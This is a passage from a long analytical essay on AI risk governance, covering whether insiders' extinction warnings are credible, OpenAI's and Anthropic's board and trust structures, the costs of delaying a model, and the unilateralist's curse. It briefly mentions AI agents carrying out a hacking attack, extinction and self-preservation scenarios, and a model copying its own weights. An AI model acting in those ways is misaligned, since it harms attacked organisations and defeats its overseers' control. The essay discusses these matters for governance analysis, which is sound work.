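Seymour thinks Coxon's and Hubinger's beliefs come from a milieu that includes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and online forums where people have long discussed "p(doom)", the probability of disaster. He doesn't accuse either of them of lying. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes a similar process across the industry. He thinks Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of brilliant men making technology nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites academic critics, including Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who contest the motives and values behind claims about AGI.

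It is hard to treat opinions as independent when the people who hold them share a subculture. Hubinger's post looked like independent confirmation of Coxon's, but the two had worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments. If fifty colleagues base their estimates on one argument, outsiders learn only what the argument is and that it is popular. Hiring probably adds to the problem, because people who fear AI have more reason to apply to a company known for worrying about it.

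Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, thinks Coxon is well placed to describe what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, and defends him against false claims about his career. But Marcus sees less reason to trust AI researchers on how wars or the wider world work. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent machine with a motive would manage to kill every human.

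Seymour would reject an earlier step in the argument. In his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers call some regular feature of its output a "goal", then treat that goal as a cause that could produce others, such as self-preservation. This objection matters less for hacking than for extinction. A chess program can beat people without wanting to win in any deep sense, but an extinction scenario requires a system that keeps pursuing something while people do everything they can to stop it. The July agents never faced that kind of resistance, since OpenAI could shut them down once it decided to.

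The best reply is that the alarm extends well beyond the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 and told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", as Ball reports. The typical machine learning researcher in the 2022 survey didn't dismiss the danger either. METR and Redwood Research are less useful as independent witnesses because they belong to the same AI safety community, and Sacks has questioned METR's independence. Hugging Face is a better witness because it was the victim and disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. The subculture objection is therefore a good reason to discount insiders' estimates of extinction risk, but not much of a reason to doubt the incidents.

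### Refuges and hypocrisy

In October 2026 Altman told Reuters that society would have to tolerate some bad things, such as hacking and scams, to get AI's benefits and keep people free to use it. Huxiu cited that interview alongside his 2016 stockpile and accused the AI elite of asking everyone else to bear the risk while keeping a way out. It also mentioned Mark Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii, whose planning documents include an underground refuge of about 465 square metres. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Dupré, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg has called it a "little shelter". The complaint is older than the recent alarm. *Why Billionaires Are Obsessed With the Apocalypse* (Pollen, 2024) reviewed a book on the subject, Douglas Rushkoff's *Survival of the Richest*.

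The facts don't fully support the accusation, since Altman's supplies suit other disasters better and no Anthropic employee is known to have bought remote land. Even a finished bunker wouldn't make its owner's warning false, and would suggest that the owner meant it. *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) points out, in a discussion of everyday AI use, that people can use a charge of hypocrisy to dismiss a concern. Senator Bernie Sanders instead responded to the news that executives were planning for a public revolt by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* (2026).

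The complaint about fairness still holds. Altman may be right that some hacking is worth accepting, just as most countries accept some road deaths in return for cars. But the people who make road laws also use the roads, and voters can replace them. The public has no similar control over an AI executive who decides how much risk other people should live with.

### What a motive can prove

A selfish motive can make a company's warning of an AI disaster worthless as evidence, but it rarely makes the warning evidence of safety. Suppose someone puts the chance of disaster at 2% before hearing the warning. If the company would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, because warnings sell products, the estimate should stay at 2%. If the company is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real, the estimate should rise to about 4%. It should fall only if the company is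 more likely to warn when there is no danger, and a company would rarely have reason to behave that way.

Even a sincere warning from a scientist can be mistaken. The biologist Paul Ehrlich believed his 1968 warning that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but he was badly wrong.

Critics and their readers have motives of their own. Sacks invests in technology, and Jones was writing for a campaign against it. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that much of the left has persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks the best-known reassuring essay on AI is popular mainly because readers, herself included, want it to be true.

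### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They called AI normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which can transform society without being anything like a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI alters society.

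Their example is medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs faster but clinical trials will still take years. They want researchers to ask how testing could safely become faster, and they don't treat the delay as a reason to relax. They are equally critical of people who defend existing institutions no matter what, such as opponents of self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Kapoor and colleagues also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. Most tests use tasks with easily checked answers, and AI has advanced rapidly on these, but they see a "growing chasm" on open-ended work. When frontier agents wrote research papers for one of their projects, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. They published this on 10 November, the day Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The two findings can both be right,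 since Anthropic's did not rest on what its current models could do. But anyone who expects AI research to be automated soon should be able to explain why the papers were still so poor.

They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think it is enough to make models safe or keep them out of the wrong hands. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. A hospital could prepare to work for a week without its network, and a bank could keep offline backups and practise restoring them. Such measures help against a criminal, a hostile state or a runaway agent, and people can agree to fund them even if they disagree about the probability of extinction.

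The argument's weakness is that slow institutions delay AI's benefits more reliably than its harms. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system, while a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. Resilience is also slow to build and offers little protection against the worst cases. Kapoor and colleagues make a strong case for spending much more public money on resilience, but they give companies no reason to neglect a tested way of stopping a model, which costs far less than protecting every hospital.

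## Whether boards and trusts can hold out against commercial pressure

A company can have a tested way of stopping a model and never use it, because someone has to give the order and accept the lost revenue. In an ordinary company, shareholders can replace directors who give such orders too often. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to prevent this by giving people with no financial stake power over the board. Only OpenAI's arrangement has been tested in an open conflict, which the directors lost within a week.

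### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote on the board's members. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman. It publicly explained that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but gave no examples.

Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, quickly offered Altman a job running a new AI research group, and jobs for colleagues who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Ilya Sutskever signed their letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

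Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. But many employees were also loyal to Altman, or angry that nobody would tell them what he had done.

Reporters learned that the directors had asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he had declined. Sutskever later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the companies had discussed a merger, but he did not know which had approached the other first.

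The New York Times reported that when executives warned that OpenAI might collapse, Helen Toner, one of the directors, replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. This was a correct reading of the nonprofit's purpose, since the directors' duty was to humanity and not to the company's survival. But destroying OpenAI would have served the mission only if the work had stopped too. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have carried on with much the same work, and the nonprofit would have had no say in it.

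Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

People often describe the OpenAI board's removal of Altman as a failed attempt to put safety ahead of profit, and Gioino writes that the directors reportedly acted partly over safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board, blamed a breakdown in trust and concluded that the directors' decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The two explanations therefore overlap, because a board can't make good decisions about safety if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it.

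The case is weak evidence, though, of what would happen if a board delayed a launch and published its reasons, because the directors were not trying to block a model and had no failed test to show. Staff have much less cause to revolt over a six-week delay than over the sudden removal of a popular boss, and some might support the delay.

Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is much better evidence about the limits of formal authority. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but their opponents did not need to win a vote or a lawsuit, because the staff could leave together and Microsoft, a partner with money and computers, was ready to hire them.

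### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Fried and Reiter (2026), two legal scholars at Harvard, draw a harsher lesson in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* by comparing OpenAI's former directors with those of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors, who chose their own successors, overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel.

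According to Gioino, seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in response, and Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. Some of that fall probably had other causes. Unilever then overruled the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and Israeli-controlled territories, which the directors had wanted to prevent. It later spun off its entire ice cream business.

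Fried thinks OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They believed Altman could not lead a safe OpenAI, but he is still there, and they and many safety researchers have left. Sutskever and Mira Murati, interim chief executive during the crisis, both founded AI companies after leaving, and neither gave anyone similar power over investors.

This is a good reason for a board not to pick a fight without allies, but a weaker reason to deny it the power to delay a model. Unilever could completely undo the licensing decision, and OpenAI could reinstate Altman, but if a board holds back a model for three weeks and is then overruled, the engineers have still had three weeks to fix it.

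### OpenAI's new structure

OpenAI completed a reorganisation on 28 October 2025 that turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, oversee charities and could have sued to stop the plan. Rob Bonta of California told Fortune (2025) that he would not sue because his office had secured concessions, including on safety.

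Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The most important one for drastic measures requires the corporation's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide questions of safety and security. The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce a risk or block the release of a model.

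The two states kept some power for themselves. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice of significant corporate governance changes among the conditions. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* explains that the foundation must give 21 days' notice of any restriction of its governance rights, and that the attorneys general can go to court over disputes about the conditions. This process leaves enough time to object to a rule change, but it would be far too slow in an emergency involving a model.

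Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board tried to assert its authority by firing chief executive Sam Altman. But Altman was reinstated within days, so the episode does little to support those who defend the nonprofit's control.

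The foundation and the company have nearly the same directors, and people who approved a launch as directors of the company are unlikely to find much wrong with it when they review it as directors of the foundation. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, so the person with the most important job has some distance from the business. But Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the present directors and that they are not "really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023".

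There is no public example of the committee overruling OpenAI's executives. The executives gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, so that decision doesn't show what happens when the committee objects to a launch they want. A power to halt releases would not have prevented the July attack, since it came mainly from a research prototype. The committee's power to require other precautions might have covered it, if the committee had known about the danger.

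OpenAI has delayed its public share offering, NPR reported in September 2026, but it still depends on private investors who expect a return. Fried predicted in June that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. The delay puts off any such request. Their answer would test the two states' resolve much better than the original negotiations did, because refusing could then cost OpenAI's investors a great deal of money.

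### Who controls Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document an American company must submit before it first sells shares to the public. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to make decisions.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
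| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choosing and removing most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

Anthropic's board has seven seats, four of which the trust fills. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the founders can choose the other three directors by themselves in the general vote. Ordinary shareholders can sell their shares but can't vote any director out.

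The founders have to act as a group. If most of them can't agree, their special share follows the votes of the Class A shareholders, and it lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. They can also name successors in a confidential ranked list, as Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. Shareholders therefore don't know who might later help control the company.

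The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic listed. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity. The others are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That is fair, because none of these four became known for work on AI safety, although it is one of the fields in which Anthropic wants trustees to have expertise.

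*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's S-1 explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic's safety policy gives the trust a few extra powers, such as requesting outside reviews, but if the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would mostly have to rely on the directors they had chosen.

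*Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by the LessWrong user loops (2026), finds that in October the trust had chosen three directors and left its fourth seat, which would have completed its majority, empty. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the board had split evenly over whether to withhold a model. The trust could have prevented this by filling its fourth seat.

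The trust also lacks full control over one of its four seats. The Chinese news site ifeng, relaying a report by TechCrunch, says Anthropic's employees vote if a board committee refuses to approve the trust's choice of this "designated" director, or its decision to remove the director without alleging misconduct. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that a special class of employee shares would break ties on some issues.

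The trust has three seats without this condition and the founders have three, so the employees could end up deciding who holds the balance. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and this seat may be one way they could do so. Anthropic's staff might well vote for caution, since many of them are worried about what they are building. But OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's employees own shares that could lose value if the company delays a model.

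### Who could end the trust

Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, described a way around it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time. The paper calls this "a kind of failsafe" for shareholders.

Fried, who looks at Anthropic's structure partly from an investor's point of view, thinks it is better than OpenAI's because a large enough majority of investors can remove the trustees. He expects the trustees to back off if investors strongly object to their plans. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, treats the same power as a reason to doubt that the trust matters at all. The post has the better argument for anyone who wants the trust to resist commercial pressure, because trustees who give way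 whenever investors are angry are not much of a check on them. How serious this is depends on the size of the majority required. Trustees would have little to fear if removing them took a nearly unanimous vote.

Press accounts put the threshold for overriding or ending the trust at 85%. Neither the opening summary in the S-1 nor the charter in force before the listing confirms that figure. The summary describes the trust's powers but doesn't state what vote would override or end it. According to loops, the charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust and required the trust's own consent to convert its special share into ordinary ones. The mechanism is therefore probably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published when loops wrote in early October. The 85% figure may be right, but the wording of that agreement is what counts.

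The wording matters even more now that the founders have their special share. If the threshold is 85% and the count includes all general votes, the founders' share would provide 50.1 points and Class A shareholders would have to provide another 34.9 out of their 49.9, or about 70% of their votes. Nobody could then end the trust without the founders. If the count excludes the founders' special share, outside shareholders have much more influence. The listing may therefore have made the trust less vulnerable to outside investors but more dependent on the founders, whom it is supposed to supervise.

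### What the law lets directors do

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good.

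The statute doesn't tell directors how much weight to give each of these. It protects directors who want to be cautious but rarely requires caution. Directors meet their duty if they are properly informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A board that held back a model for six months and lost billions of dollars would almost certainly win any lawsuit about it, and a board that released the model despite objections from its safety staff would probably win too.

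Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares, so many pension funds and quite a few rich individuals could qualify. A hospital that lost power in a cyberattack could not bring this kind of claim, because the public benefit purpose does not give directors a duty to outsiders. It would have to sue the company on other grounds, after the damage was done.

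Shareholders who did sue would face further obstacles. Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing these interests, even if a launch would make that director much richer. And unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith, which makes it hard to win damages from the director personally.

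A company can also drop its public benefit status more easily than it used to. Delaware once required a two-thirds shareholder vote, but since 2020 a company has needed only board approval and a simple majority of the shareholder vote, unless its charter requires more. Anthropic's founders have that majority, but they would still need the board's approval, and the directors chosen by the trust could refuse to give it.

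OpenAI has the stronger rule on safety decisions, because its directors must put the mission first and two attorneys general can enforce the agreement. Anthropic better separates the people who run the company from the people who choose most of its directors. That separation is probably worth more during a crisis, because a rule that puts the mission first doesn't help if every director believes that launching the model serves the mission.

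### What a delay would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's shareholders can't replace the board, so its directors don't have to worry much about losing their jobs after a bad quarter, but they still have to make sure the company can pay its bills.

In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about 47% more than in the second quarter. Suppose it withholds its next model and growth in the following quarter falls to 20%. The 20% is an assumption, since nobody outside the company knows how much of its growth depends on one launch.

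| | Growth stays at 47% | Growth falls to 20% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next quarter | $25.0 billion | $20.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| The quarter after, if growth is 47% in both cases | $36.7 billion | $30.0 billion | $6.7 billion |

The second row shows why a short delay can be expensive. Even if growth recovered at once, Anthropic would be growing from a smaller base and would lose about $11.3 billion in revenue over two quarters. It could recover some of this when the model came out if customers had only postponed their spending. Profit would also fall by less than revenue, because Anthropic would need less computing power if it sold less AI, although it might have to pay for computers it had already ordered.

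Anthropic can afford this. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share offering and a private sale to other companies. The first quarter's lost revenue would be about 4% of that.

The main difficulty is how much Anthropic has promised to spend. Its filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Other accounts give lower totals, partly because they count different things. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts future leases alone at $417 billion, and Mowshowitz puts the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

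About $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the 12 months after 30 September, according to Zinner. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion over a year, which would not quite cover those commitments even if it paid no salaries. The money from the offering covers the gap for now. But Anthropic signed these contracts expecting to keep growing fast, so a pause of a year or more would be much harder to afford than a pause of one quarter.

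Some of Anthropic's financing also depends directly on growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic withheld a model, it could miss a target and lose access to money just when it needed it more. Anthropic keeps the roughly $10 billion that Google paid for shares in November whatever happens to its revenue, but Zinner says that another $10 billion of conditional financing remains.

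Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered to lend it up to $42 billion to help pay the rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If it borrowed the full amount, it would owe about $3.8 billion more after a year. Borrowing this way would make a delay easier to get through but leave Anthropic with more to repay afterwards. Zinner adds that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

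The November offering also began a long period in which Anthropic must ask investors for patience. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market. Investors who accept this may also accept a delayed model, particularly if Anthropic warned them. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's plan in the S-1 relies on using AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A board that halted that work would give up a central part of the business plan, which would hurt the company far more than the single delayed launch in the example.

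In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors should find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic's November pause on releasing new advanced models doesn't settle this, because the company had just received the proceeds of a record share sale. A pause will be a harder test if it comes after two disappointing quarters, with a large payment due and a rival's better model already on sale.

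### What a board should settle beforehand

Directors can't remove this pressure, but they can make many decisions before it becomes intense. They should start by writing down which findings would delay a model, whether the delay would cover internal use, and what evidence would end it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that leaders won't keep a trigger that could stop everything indefinitely while rivals continue. A failed honesty test might instead delay a release for 30 days, while evidence that a model had copied its own weights would end all use except supervised investigation.

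The board should also set aside money for safety delays. In the example, two quarters of slower growth would cost Anthropic about $11.3 billion in revenue, or just under 10% of what it raised in November. If it kept that much cash in reserve, directors could approve a delay without first asking the finance department whether the company could afford it.

In an emergency, one named executive should be able to stop a model immediately, and two directors who don't work for the company should be able to extend the stop for perhaps 14 days. Restarting should be harder than stopping, so Anthropic could require most of the directors chosen by its trust to approve a restart. It could also fill any empty seat among those directors within 60 days, so that vacancies don't leave the decision to the chief executive.

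If the dispute is with the chief executive, the board needs a replacement who has agreed to stay and an explanation it can give staff on the first day. OpenAI's directors had neither when they fired Sam Altman. They went through two interim chief executives in four days, and because they didn't explain their reasons, Altman's supporters offered their own explanations. The directors should also have asked beforehand what Microsoft would do, because a board that depends on one supplier for computing should know whether that supplier would hire its staff.

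Directors need advice from people whom the chief executive can't dismiss. The board should hire its own lawyers and technical evaluators, give them access to unreleased models and the underlying test results, and meet them regularly without management present. Anthropic's trustees need this at least as much, because they have to judge whether their directors are handling a highly technical risk well. A company of this size could easily afford two or three full-time researchers.

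Staff pay is harder to fix. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could see that supporting the board might cost them a large sum, and nobody had offered to protect them. A company could promise that shares will keep vesting during a safety delay, and that it will reschedule any planned sale of employees' shares rather than cancel it. If a bonus depends on launching a model by a certain date, the company should extend the deadline by the length of the delay. Senior executives shouldn't have bonuses tied to launches. None of this protects employees if the share price falls, so the company could also pay safety staff more in cash and less in shares.

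Finally, the board should decide what to tell investors and lenders. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's S-1 played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. If he is right, that was a mistake, because investors who were clearly warned have less reason to feel cheated by a delay. The company should state in its regular reports that it may withhold a finished model, and estimate what a quarter's delay could cost. If a model fails a test badly enough to threaten its launch, the company should bar everyone who knows from trading its shares until it has told the public. It should also try to renegotiate its financing so that a documented safety delay postpones any revenue target by the same number of days. Google might refuse, but Anthropic would be better off learning that before it has a dangerous model to withhold.

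## Whether one group or one company should act alone

A board can set aside money for a delay and still refuse to order one, and employees who disagree may then want to act without it. A company that does order a delay can't make its rivals do the same. The employees and the company would both be acting unilaterally, which means without the agreement of others who have a say or a stake in the decision. The employees may be mistaken about the danger, and even a company that is right about the danger may not reduce it by acting alone.

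### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits earlier and hadn't, but it took only one person who thought it was a good idea. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate how, when several people can each take a step alone, the step goes ahead as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile. The outcome therefore depends on the highest estimate of the step's value, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high.

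If each person with access to a model can delete it without the others' agreement, the most alarmed of them decides for everyone, because that person expects the most benefit from deleting it.

In the paper's mathematical model, each person's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. If p is the chance that one person wrongly approves of a harmful step, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the step's true value is one standard deviation of those errors below zero. Then p is about 16%, and the chance that someone takes the harmful step is about 50% in a group of four and about 82% in a group of ten. The people in the model all want the best for everyone, and they are as likely to underestimate the step's value as to overestimate it.

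A company can reduce the problem a lot by requiring a few people to agree. Suppose ten employees can each delete a model. Each has a 5% chance of judging a safe model to be dangerous and a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous one. These figures are invented, as are the inputs to all the calculations that follow.

If ten employees can each delete a model, and each independently has a 95% chance of correctly judging a safe model to be safe, the chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%. There is therefore about a 40% chance that at least one of them deletes it.

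| Staff who must agree | Chance of deleting a safe model | Chance of deleting a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 40% | 99.99% |
| Two | 8.6% | 99.8% |
| Three | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| Six | 0.0003% | 63% |
| All ten | Almost zero | 0.6% |

Requiring three people instead of one to approve deleting a model makes a mistaken deletion about 35 times less likely, and the group still catches nearly every real danger. The difference matters more if dangerous models are rare. If one model in 100 is dangerous, a company that lets anyone delete a model will delete about 40 safe ones for every dangerous one, compared with about one under the three-person rule.

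### Why real groups do worse

These figures are too favourable because they assume that the ten people make their mistakes independently, which colleagues rarely do. In the extreme case, all ten believe the same report, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real danger 60% of the time, so the group is no more reliable than one person. The three-person rule then deletes a safe model 5% of the time, about four times as often as in the table, and misses 40% of real dangers instead of about 1%. Real teams fall between these two cases.

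Group pressure can make both mistaken action and missed dangers more likely. A respected colleague may talk two others into a mistaken deletion, or people who have noticed something alarming may keep quiet because nobody else seems worried. If only half of those who recognise a real danger are willing to say so, each person's chance of recognising it and speaking up falls from 60% to 30%, and a group using the three-person rule catches the danger only about 62% of the time.

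Companies can partly correct for this by asking people to write down their judgements before discussing them. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people "comply in action, defy in thought", which means forming their own opinion but letting the group decide what to do. It also matters who the three people are. A comment on the internet forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites forecasting researcher Phil Tetlock's advice to become more confident when forecasters who rarely agree do agree. Three signatures from the safety team are therefore worth less than one each from the safety team, the security team and the people who trained the model.

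Someone who can't consult anyone should ask why their colleagues haven't acted. Similarly, experienced auction bidders offer less than they think an item is worth because they know the winner has often overestimated it. In one version of the paper's model, if only one person could act, they should do so whenever the step seems worthwhile at all. If four people could act, each should hold back unless the step seems better than barely worthwhile by at least one standard deviation of the likely error in their estimate.

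The paper also tests a deliberately arbitrary rule, under which the tallest person decides. This rule does much better than letting any member of the group act alone, because only one person's mistakes count. This supports naming one executive who can order a drastic measure, although companies can choose that executive on more relevant grounds than height.

### When waiting for agreement is the mistake

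The bottom row of the table shows the effect of requiring too much agreement. If all ten people have to approve, they will almost never delete a safe model, but they will act on fewer than one in 100 real dangers.

The curse also works in reverse when anyone can block a step. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council has a veto, so the member that likes a resolution least can block it. OpenAI's rules for training runs also give three leaders a veto each. If each of them wrongly objected to 5% of safe runs, the company would hold up about 14% of them. That is tolerable because a company can restart a run it held up by mistake.

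Staying silent can also be a unilateral choice. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he told nobody. After war broke out he confided in colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, and Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. He made both decisions alone, and each affected many people who had no say. An AI researcher who finds evidence of danger that nobody else has seen is in a similar position, because keeping it secret also decides the matter for everyone.

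The forum essay goes further and argues that most unilateral action has been good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. It also argues that conformity, loyalty to friends and the fear of punishment already stop people from acting alone, so there is little need for another principle against it.

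Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, the philosophers who described the curse, accept much of this. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), they warn that curing one bias while leaving its opposite in place could be like wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who would probably have lost a vote on leaking the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War if only people with the right security clearance had taken part, but might have won one that included the public.

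Staff at AI companies face plenty of pressure to keep quiet because they may lose their jobs or unvested shares, and some would face legal risks. Asking them to be more deferential could easily do harm. But the essay's examples support speaking up and refusing orders much better than they support destroying things. Semmelweis's colleagues could have stopped washing their hands if he had been wrong. Petrov used his own judgement to avoid contributing to a nuclear war, which nobody could have undone. Ellsberg is a harder case because nobody could take back the papers he leaked, and his decision also depends most on who gets a vote.

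*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains why the curse causes little trouble in many parts of life. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangerous ones. The curse matters most where society has no such checks, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies. Armstrong thought future AI would fall into all three categories. A company can supply some of the missing checks by letting one person stop a model and having others review the decision.

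### What one company achieves by stopping

When a company stops training, its rivals still have their models, whereas an employee who deletes the only copies of a model at least gets rid of that one.

If three developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If one company stops, the new figure depends mainly on how the other two respond.

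| What the developers do | Yearly risk at each active developer | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| All three continue | 2% | 5.9% |
| One stops and the others don't react | 2% | 4.0% |
| One stops and the others speed up a little | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| One stops and the others speed up a lot | 3% | 5.9% |
| All continue, but the leader's research makes its rivals safer | 2% at the leader, 1% at each rival | 4.0% |

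The race argument holds that a company shouldn't stop alone because its rivals will carry on, perhaps less carefully. In this example, the argument succeeds only if both rivals increase their risk by half. The last row shows that if the rivals don't react, the leader would have to halve the risk at both other companies, or greatly reduce its own, to do as much good by continuing as by stopping.

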